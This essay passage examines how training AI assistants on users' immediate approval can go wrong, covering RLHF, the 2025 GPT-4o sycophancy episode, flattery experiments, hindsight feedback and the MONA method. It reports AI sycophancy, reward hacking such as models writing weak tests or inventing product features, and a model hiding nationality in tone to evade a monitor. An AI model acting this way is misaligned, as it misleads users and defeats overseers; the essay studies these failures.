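Patients are the best source on whether staff were polite, explained things and gave them an appointment when they needed one. These things are part of good care, and a patient who trusts her doctor is more likely to mention a symptom or take her tablets. Patients' judgement is a poorer guide when good care is unpleasant. Fenton and colleagues give the examples of a doctor who has to bring up a patient's drug use or explain the risks of a test the patient wants. Student ratings have a similar weakness when a lecturer sets difficult problems every week.

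Asking students about specific qualities helps less than we might hope. At both universities, teachers whose students later did better got lower ratings even for clarity. At Bocconi, ratings for clarity and overall quality had a correlation of 0.89, so students may have based both on their general opinion. A lecture can also seem clear because the lecturer has left out the difficult part.

Marks in later courses would be a better measure of teaching, but a university would struggle to use them to judge individual instructors. At the Air Force Academy, an instructor one standard deviation better than average raised later marks by 0.05 standard deviations. The academy would need results from about (2/0.05)² = 1,600 students, or 80 classes of 20, to distinguish this effect from luck with a t-statistic of 2. The average instructor in the study taught about seven classes, so the one who ranked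 last on later results may just have been unlucky. The pension committee faced the same problem.

Universities keep ratings partly because they are cheap and arrive at the end of term. The statistician Philip Stark, another critic, told WUTC that most lecturers already agree that ratings don't measure what they are supposed to, and blamed their continued use on "fear of the unknown and inertia".

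## AI assistants trained on users' immediate approval

Developers train AI assistants on users' ratings of their answers, which users usually give as soon as they have read the answer. Students who rate a lecturer have at least sat through a term of classes first.

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that can already write fluent answers. The developer has it write two answers to the same question and asks a person which is better. After collecting many of these choices, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives every answer a score, and a bigger gap between two scores means people are more likely to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

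Suppose a user asks whether she should leave a steady job to open a café. One answer praises her courage, and the other points out that her savings would cover only four months' rent. If 60% of raters prefer the first, the odds in its favour are 1.5 to 1. In a common version of the method, successful training multiplies the odds that the assistant will give the first answer instead of the second by

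*1.5^(1/β)*

where *β* is the strength of a penalty that keeps the assistant close to the original model. If the original model gave the two answers equally often and *β* is 0.2, the odds become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. The assistant now praises her courage 88% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred the warning.

The raters compare answers before anyone has opened a café. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* that people often give this feedback before they have acted on an answer, checked its claims or experienced the consequences. More comparisons of the same kind would help the reward model predict first impressions, but would provide no information about whether the café survived.

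The managers in Stein's model raise current earnings at the expense of future earnings because they gain from a higher share price. An assistant can learn to favor immediate approval without any such motive. If people rate flattery highly, training will produce more of it, even if nobody at the company wants that.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy.

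OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. They reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published guide to model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

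A small change in how reward signals are weighted can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose the main signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. With 25% of the weight on user ratings, the honest answer scores higher, 0.725 to 0.675. With 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, said that the company had added a reward based on thumbs data for the first time, and that using it at all was risky.

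In OpenAI's tests before release, the update did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later described that decision as the wrong call.

By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, give expert testers more say, and let behavioural problems block a launch even when users' reactions looked good. It also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, but did not explain in either statement how it would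 measure this.

The episode is good evidence that immediate approval can mislead an experienced developer, since trial users had liked the model and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs data caused the problem, because several things changed at once. OpenAI also did not measure whether the flattery left anyone worse off.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

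Experiments can measure separately how much people like flattery and how it affects them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict where members of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds.

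| Effect of a flattering assistant, on a seven-point scale | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

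A developer that saw only the last two lines would conclude that the flattering assistant was better. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had read flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

These gaps may overstate the effect of flattery, because the experiments had no neutral assistant. In the live chats, the researchers told the comparison model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. Some of the difference may therefore come from people feeling contrite after being scolded. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Participants also answered all the questions in the same session, so the experiments measured what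 they intended to do, not what they did in the following weeks.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) dealt with two of these problems by adding a neutral assistant and following people for three weeks. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Participants with the flattering assistant found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were keener to act on the advice than those with the neutral one.

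They also became less satisfied with their dealings with other people, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, and the researchers had labelled this outcome exploratory. The flattering assistant had a clear effect on only one of the four main outcomes, narrowing the gap between how inclined people were to seek advice from friends and family and how inclined they were to seek it from the AI by 0.37 points. It had no clear effect on how well people felt others understood them, on their intellectual humility or on how favourably they rated themselves. They also spent as much time with others as before. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering assistant did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's view less, than one with a neutral assistant did.

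The null result on blame seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' findings. Much of the difference may come from the comparison assistant, which disapproved of the user in one case and was neutral in the other. If so, ordinary flattery does less harm than the headline figures suggest.

The evidence that people like flattery is firmer. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

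### Liking it less and wanting it more

Approval can change as people get used to an assistant. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship.

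In the first session, participants rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage had fallen to 4 points because people had tired of the friendly versions and warmed to the formal ones. They never found the friendly versions more helpful. But friendlier models made people 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. After a month, there was no detectable difference in emotional or social health between the two groups.

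Kirk and colleagues rightly conclude that the short-term preferences used in training overestimate people's long-term approval of such behaviour. But the friendlier versions were still ahead at the end of the month, so a developer who waited four weeks before asking which assistant was more engaging would have made the same choice, by a smaller margin. The developer would have had to measure users' health to discover that the friendliness did nothing for it.

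In another trial, the immediate signal was misleading in the opposite direction. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Talking about problems lowered people's wellbeing at first, but two to three weeks later the groups no longer differed. An assistant trained on users' mood at the end of a conversation might learn to steer people away from discussing their problems, even if those discussions did no lasting harm.

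About 76% of those who discussed a problem later said they had followed the AI's advice. This shows that people rely on it, but not that the advice was useless, because both groups had talked to an AI and a single conversation may be too little to change anyone's wellbeing. (Almost 60% of the hobby group also reported following advice, so "following" may often have meant something minor.)

Two other trials compared using AI with going without it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Some asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked the AI. Their mood, general wellbeing and working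 hours did not change detectably.

The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the trial, at 0.16 standard deviations, but only 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group answered the follow-up survey. Participants also knew which group they were in. If the effect is real, it doesn't depend on flattery, since most people in the trial used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. A correct answer to a question about a spreadsheet deserves a good rating, but that rating doesn't account for the conversation with a colleague that the answer replaced.

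By contrast, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, an app designed to improve students' wellbeing. Over a semester, loneliness fell faster among students who used the app than among those who didn't, and the users' resilience rose. They used it about three and a half days a week, although the trial required only two. An assistant can evidently be both appealing and good for people, at least when someone designs it for that purpose and checks the results.

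Gebreegziabher and colleagues come closest to comparing early and late ratings of the same answer. Their browser extension prompted eight people to rate conversations with AI, then prompted them again when it detected a related event, such as an email confirming a booking. The participants gave 71 second ratings over two weeks. They changed their minds most about trust and relevance, and usually trusted the answer less after checking it against other sources. But the study had only eight participants, who each rated six qualities, so the borderline result for trust (*p* = 0.045) could easily be due to chance.

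### The argument about alignment myopia

In November 2026, six researchers at Google and Google DeepMind named this general worry "alignment myopia", which they define as a narrow focus on users' immediate preferences, with too little attention to longer-term consequences (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*). They argue that current training assumes that what people prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them over time. They also review research on how AI use might affect people's thinking, relationships, emotions, and sense of identity and control.

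Denton and colleagues report no new experiment. They show that researchers have found many possible long-term harms, but they don't show that training on immediate approval caused them, and they acknowledge that such training is not the only cause. One study they cite followed cancer specialists for a year and found that early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. Even an honest assistant that never flattered anyone could have this effect, because people lose skills they stop practising. Whether the loss is a harm depends on whether the specialist will need the skill again, for example to notice when the AI is wrong.

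Anderson, Kumar and colleagues make a narrower case in *Position*, an August 2026 position paper. They accept that immediate preference is a reasonable target for coding, summaries and other work users can judge at once, but they are concerned about advice on people's lives. If someone keeps asking why a romantic interest hasn't replied, "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer each time, and no single answer would deserve a bad rating. Repeated for weeks, though, it can keep the user from facing the truth.

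Developers keep using early ratings because they are plentiful and each one applies to a single answer. If a user regrets a decision after three months and 200 answers, a developer cannot easily tell which answer led to it. Engineers call this the credit-assignment problem.

This paper is also an argument rather than a test. Its evidence includes the trials by Cheng and Luettgau and their colleagues, along with press reports of users whose delusions deepened during long conversations. These reports show that the harm can be severe, but not how often it happens. Anderson and colleagues propose that developers offer at least one optional mode that they train and test for long-term wellbeing. Denton and colleagues want training itself to draw on evidence gathered over days, months and years. Neither paper shows that an assistant trained in this way would leave people better off.

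The trials show that people tend to prefer flattering and friendly answers, and the GPT-4o episode suggests that training on users' approval can produce more such answers. The evidence of later harm to ordinary users is weaker, with small effects and many null results. But the longest trial of flattery lasted three weeks, and the researchers used older models, so larger effects could appear over years or with more capable assistants.

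### What the developer gains

Developers have their own incentives to favour responses that please users immediately. Anderson and colleagues point to usage-based pricing and customer retention targets, which reward continued conversation even when users would be better off with less. Cheng and colleagues make a similar point about flattery, which made people more likely to say they would return. In small trials before a launch, OpenAI tracks how much people use the new model as well as whether they like it.

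The incentive depends on how the company charges. If customers pay a fixed monthly fee, longer conversations bring in no more money, and the company pays for the computing power each answer uses. It therefore gains most from customers who use the assistant just enough to keep paying. It would still want them to feel satisfied when the next payment is due, whether or not last month's advice has turned out well.

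Switching from immediate ratings to customer retention would lengthen the evaluation window, but Denton and colleagues warn that this approach has already had disappointing results at companies that recommend videos and posts. These companies once aimed for clicks, then switched to measures such as whether people still used the service months later. The later measures often missed the same harms because people can keep returning to something that does them no good.

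Frequent releases leave little time to learn about slow effects. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. A four-week trial like the one by Kirk and colleagues could fit between two updates, though it would delay each launch. By the end of a year-long trial, the company would have replaced the tested model several times.

Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were friendlier, by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. We would expect this if companies were competing for immediate approval. But users may simply like friendlier assistants, and in the trial a moderate amount of friendliness did no measurable harm to users' health.

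### Other training signals and the freedom to leave

Developers can reply that they train on more than approval. For many tasks, they can check the result at once, for instance by running a program to see whether it works, and a flattering comment will not make faulty code pass a test. Problems can still appear later, as when code that works today proves hard to maintain, but the gap between early and later results is much smaller than it is for advice about a marriage.

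Written principles offer some protection where no such check exists. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model judges answers against a list of principles, which reduces the need for human ratings. A principle against flattery can lead the model to mark down an answer that most users would like. Denton and colleagues object that these methods still generally judge one answer at a time, so they would probably approve each reassuring message about the romantic interest. OpenAI released the update even though its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025.

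Experts may also notice what users miss, as OpenAI's testers did. Like users, they judge the model before its advice has had any consequences, but they know what to look for. OpenAI had to choose between the unease of a few testers and favourable figures from users, and it relied on the figures.

Finally, users who feel let down can switch to another assistant, so a company that wants to keep them has reason to serve them well. This works best when users can see the fault. GPT-4o's flattery was so obvious that OpenAI reversed it within days. Subtler flattery is harder to punish because users may not recognise it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people called the flattering assistant objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. Users may also blame someone else for the results. For example, a user whose assistant assures her that she owes her sister no apology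 may blame her sister when the two stop speaking.

Customers' complaints can also push a company towards flattery. Anderson and colleagues note that users objected when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became colder. Some of those who disliked the colder version might have changed their minds, as people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues gradually came to like the formal versions more. But those participants had agreed to come back every weekday for a month, whereas a dissatisfied customer can leave after the first conversation.

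## Which remedies carry over to AI assistants

Deferred pay makes a banker more careful today because she expects it, but the bank has to pay her extra for waiting. An AI assistant in training has no savings or career, so a developer who waits a year for a rating doesn't have to compensate it. But the rating can't affect the assistant until it arrives, because training can only use results that the developer already has or can predict or simulate.

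A developer who wants to train on results that appear long after a conversation has to find out what happened, work out which answer contributed to it, and train on that information before replacing the model. That may leave little time, since OpenAI made a major update to GPT-4o about every ten weeks in its first year. A result that takes six months to appear could still help train a later model, as long as that model faces similar questions and gives similar advice.

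Developers have a large advantage over people who judge human agents because they can run randomized experiments on many users. A pension committee may need 16 years to tell a good fund manager from a lucky one, because each manager has only one record. A developer can randomly assign users to two versions of an assistant and ask them six months later whether they regret a decision. If 20% of one group and 22% of the other regret it, about 3,300 users in each group would give an expected t-statistic of 2. Random assignment also lets the developer attribute the difference to the version, though not to a particular answer.

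### Rating advice after its consequences

Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose a form of hindsight feedback in which raters see a simulation of what happens next before they give a rating.

Suppose a conversation ends at time *k*. The user then acts on the advice, and her utility is the total reward over the next *N* steps, with later rewards discounted by *γ*:

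*U = Σ γᵗ·r(sₜ, aₜ)*, for *t* from *k* to *k + N*

Here *s* is the state of the world and *a* is what the user does. The foresight value is the utility she expects given her own beliefs at the end of the conversation. The hindsight value is the utility that a separate model of the world predicts without access to the conversation. Both depend on the assistant's answer, because the answer affects what she does. But only the foresight value also rises when the assistant makes her too optimistic about the results.

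In the main test, a customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has three to choose from. The assistant can see all the products' features, but the customer cannot. She scores 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product without the feature. Otherwise, her score is the lowest price of any product with the feature divided by the price she paid. If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, she scores 1 for buying the first and 0.77 for buying the second.

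Liang and colleagues trained two small language models on this task and on similar ones about restaurants and online courses, using 10,000 comparisons for each. A larger model played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two conversations. When it chose before seeing the outcome, one assistant learned to claim features that products did not have. On a scale from −1 to 1, customers' average rating reached 0.97 while their true utility fell to −0.71. When the larger model chose after seeing the simulated outcome, the average rating was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18.

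Two hundred people then shopped with one of two trained assistants. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase had the feature they needed, and rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
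| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first line could not have told the two assistants apart. This is the most direct evidence that later ratings can produce a better assistant, but the task was easy for the method. The assistant's false claims were about facts already in its instructions, so a rater with the product list could have caught them without waiting. Participants also spent no money of their own and learned the outcome within minutes, whereas a decision such as whether to leave a job to open a café is much harder to simulate.

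Training on shopping with hindsight feedback slightly reduced flattery on a separate test, which measures how far a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences. The score fell from 68.5% before training to 66.7%, while training on immediate feedback raised it to 70.0%.

### When the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight feedback helps even if the simulation contains errors, because the assistant's words cannot influence those errors. They tested this by simulating outcomes with the small assistant's own model. True utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback.

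This is reassuring about occasional errors, but not about a simulator that consistently errs in one direction. Suppose 40% of cafés like the user's survive, but the simulator assumes 70%. If survival is worth 1 to her and failure −1, opening the café is worth −0.2 on average, but the simulator estimates +0.4. Training would then favour answers that encourage her to open it, so she would get bad advice even though the assistant had not manipulated anybody.

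A rater may also see too little of the outcome. In one case that Liang and colleagues describe as a failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended a $950 model without mentioning a $770 one that also had them. The simulation showed that the dishwasher she bought had adjustable racks, but showed nothing about the products she had not bought. Researchers who study cancelled projects have the same difficulty.

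### Asking users again

Real outcomes avoid the simulator's errors, but developers have to collect them. Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a browser extension that asks users for a second rating. To decide when to ask, it sorts conversations by topic and monitors the user's Gmail for a message on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation. The user's browsing history stays on her computer unless she agrees to share the part between the two ratings.

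Participants rated only 71 of their 182 recorded conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. That was long enough for participants to discover some mistakes. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the employer had repealed it. But 44 hours is too short to judge a career change, and 69% of the conversations were about homework.

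Payments to participants were $5 to $11 per second rating, though the money also covered other surveys. A developer with a large user base could ask for only a tap on the screen, but people who reply months later may differ from those who don't. For example, someone whose café failed may have stopped using the assistant.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not train a model on the second ratings. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes that developers take this step by turning measures collected over time into rewards or limits for training. For example, training could penalise a model when users' messages suggest that they are losing a skill. It would be hard to know whether the model was responsible because, as Denton and colleagues point out, many other things in users' lives affect such outcomes. They add that the evidence usually arrives after a developer has finished the model. Randomised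 comparisons would separate the model's effect from other influences, at least for whole versions of an assistant.

### Predicting late results from early ones

A developer who cannot wait for late results can try to predict them from several early ones. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) explains how to do this with two datasets. One comes from an experiment that has recorded only early results. The other is older and includes both early and late results, so it shows how well each early measure predicts the late one. The researcher uses these relationships to predict the experiment's late result, and this prediction is called the surrogate index.

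Suppose older data show that satisfaction after a year, on a 100-point scale, is higher by 0.2 points for each extra point of satisfaction on the first day and by 0.5 points for each extra point after a month. A new version of an assistant raises first-day satisfaction by 6 points and lowers one-month satisfaction by 4. The predicted effect after a year is

*0.2 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = −0.8*

so the developer should not release it, even though users liked it more on the first day.

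The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the new version affects the late result only through the early measures. Once we know a user's early ratings and background, knowing which version she used should not help predict the late result. The assumption fails if, for example, the new version slowly weakens her writing and neither rating reflects it. The relationship between early and late results must also be the same in both sets of data, which is doubtful if the older data come from a very different model.

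Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. In one location, they used results from the first six quarters to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than if they had waited for the full nine years of results. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) compared the method's estimates with the real results of nine long trials in development economics and found that the estimates tended to be too low.

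Those programmes were not designed to improve the index. Athey and colleagues warn that an early measure can fail when someone designs a treatment that improves only that measure. If most advertisements are informative, people who click on them are more likely to buy. But a misleading advertisement can attract clicks without making anyone want the product, so clicks stop predicting sales. Athey and colleagues add that "teaching to the test" can likewise break the link between test scores and later success. Reinforcement learning carries the same risk because it searches for whatever raises the reward.

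Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, for example, looked for an early signal that predicted whether new users of Meta's chatbot would still be active in their second week. They chose the heart emoji, which users attach to about one message in a thousand. A user's odds of staying were 8% higher when hearts made up an extra 10 percentage points of their first-day feedback measure. A model trained to predict hearts also ranked ten versions of the chatbot well, with a correlation of 0.95 between the predicted and actual rates of hearts. Meta had not trained any of these versions to earn hearts.

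Han and colleagues then trained the chatbot to earn hearts. The version with the strongest incentive received 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Users often gave hearts at the end of a friendly conversation, and too much of this training led the chatbot to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" A heart given for a cheerful goodbye is probably a poor guide to whether the chatbot helped the user.

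Early measures can still be useful. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that short and long experiments rarely point in opposite directions. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 tests. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), using a surrogate index to choose how to treat customers worked about as well as waiting for 18 months of revenue data, although Sigerson and colleagues note that the comparison had little statistical power. Choosing directly on the first few months of revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing policy.

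An index is therefore safer for checking a finished model than for training one. But a developer who tests 100 versions and releases the highest-scoring one will still tend to pick a version that benefits from errors in the index.

### Longer trials and separate goals

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment. Facebook once switched off its penalties for clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts shown to them. After two years they were less active than other users, so a one-month trial would have supported the wrong decision.

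At least seven platforms have run experiments on a single feature for three months or more. An AI developer that replaces its models every few months could run a long trial on a behaviour instead of a model. It might give a random 1% of users less flattering answers in every version it releases for a year. Such a trial would measure the effect of a changing series of models, which Sigerson and colleagues list as an unsolved problem, but it would still show whether less flattery left people better off, provided the developer measured something other than user activity.

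Some investment firms use lockups or long contracts to protect their managers from impatient clients. An assistant doesn't need this protection, because user numbers give it no incentive unless someone builds them into its training. Meta did so indirectly by choosing a training signal that predicted return visits. A developer could keep usage figures out of training and let a separate team that isn't judged on growth decide whether a model is ready.

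The people who set these goals are agents in the ordinary sense, with bonuses and careers. If a product manager's bonus depends on this quarter's active users, she has a reason to favour a flattering model, whatever the official training goals. The evidence on deferred pay applies much more directly to her than to the assistant.

### Withdrawing a model

A developer can withdraw a harmful model and retrain it, as OpenAI did within days of the GPT-4o update. This works faster than clawback in that replacing a model changes every copy the company runs, and nobody has to go to court. But clawback also influences bankers who have done nothing wrong yet, because they know they could lose money. Withdrawing one model does not deter the next, which will behave better only if the developer changes its training, though lawsuits and lost customers may deter the company. Withdrawal also does not help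 someone who has already left her job on the old model's advice.

Retraining also depends on noticing the fault. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which kill the vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones. A developer who penalises only the flattery its tests detect may end up with an assistant that flatters in ways the tests miss.

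### The case against longer horizons

A longer horizon may not be an improvement, even if the developer can manage it, because an assistant rewarded for distant results has more ways to bring them about, and some may be bad for the user. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant for how satisfied people are after six months. The assistant could raise its score by giving good advice, but also by lowering people's expectations in the first month or discouraging them from talking to friends who might tell them the advice was poor.

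Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, in which several steps together earn a high reward in a way the developer did not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce it because training maximises the total over all steps:

*r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …*

A step that earns little now may still be worthwhile if it makes later rewards easier to get. Their method, MONA, considers only one step at a time and maximises

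*r + A*

where *r* is the immediate reward and *A* is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what follows. The system can still carry out long plans, but training rewards only steps that make sense to the overseer when the system takes them.

Two experiments with MONA used a language model. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, which bad programs could pass. With MONA, the model earned a lower score in training, but its programs did better on thorough tests it had not been shown.

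In the other task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided whether to lend based only on its summary. Farquhar and colleagues had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more gloomily than those of a Welsh applicant with the same income and expenses, then rejected the English applicant based on that tone. The model trained with MONA did not do this.

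In Stein's account of companies, the manager's short horizon causes the harm. MONA deliberately gives the system a short horizon and relies on the overseer to have a long one. This works only if the overseer can foresee what will help, which raters seem to find difficult for personal advice. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the method would also rule out good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Their example is a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The move baffled experts before they saw that it was brilliant. In a simple grid game, MONA could still work when the overseer's estimates were somewhat inaccurate, but judging advice about a marriage is far more complex.

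MONA also does not stop flattery, because a flattering answer can earn a high rating in a single step. Hindsight feedback is aimed at flattery, but Farquhar and colleagues object that it makes the reward depend on results again. When they judged each loan summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision, the hidden signals about nationality returned. Liang and colleagues keep the conversation from the model that simulates the world, but the simulated customer still acts on the conversation, so training could favour answers that steer her towards whatever the simulator rates highly.

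For now, flattery in single answers seems a more common problem than long plans for assistants that only give advice, which favours hindsight feedback. The danger from long plans grows when an assistant remembers users for months or acts on their behalf. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, but those were much weaker than today's. A developer might combine hindsight feedback with MONA by giving overseers records of how similar advice turned out for other people, while still rewarding each answer before anyone knows how that answer turned out. The records would need to include advice from people or unrelated systems, since an assistant's own past results could already reflect its influence on users.

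### Who decides what is good for the user

All these methods need a measure of the user's long-run interest. In the shopping test, the user had stated what she wanted, so nobody had to decide for her. Most requests for personal advice don't include such a statement. If a woman asks for help writing an angry message to her sister, a developer who trains the assistant to preserve family ties would push it towards talking her out of it. But she may have good reasons to end the relationship, and the developer knows much less about them than she does.

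Denton and colleagues acknowledge that this may be paternalistic, and that ideas of a good life differ between people and cultures. They want developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and according to which values. Doing so would make these choices easier to criticise, but developers would still be making them for all their users.

Using people's own later judgement seems more respectful than using the company's, but a later judgement isn't always better. Someone may come to accept a bad outcome, or the assistant may have changed what they want. The judgement also depends on when people are asked. A student may resent a demanding tutor in May, be grateful in September and have forgotten the subject five years later.

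A person can also reasonably care more about the present. An owner might put off repairs to pay for an operation, and a user might want comfort tonight and no advice. Neither preference is short-termism, and an assistant that ignored the user's request for the sake of a rating next year would serve her badly.

The objection is much weaker when the long-run signal affects what the assistant tells people and leaves the choice to them. The assistant can point out that the café owner's savings would cover only four months' rent, and then help her find premises. Developers could use late results to learn which warnings people were later glad to have received, and users could turn the warnings off. It is harder to justify training an assistant to change what people want, or to withhold help until they choose what the developer thinks is best.
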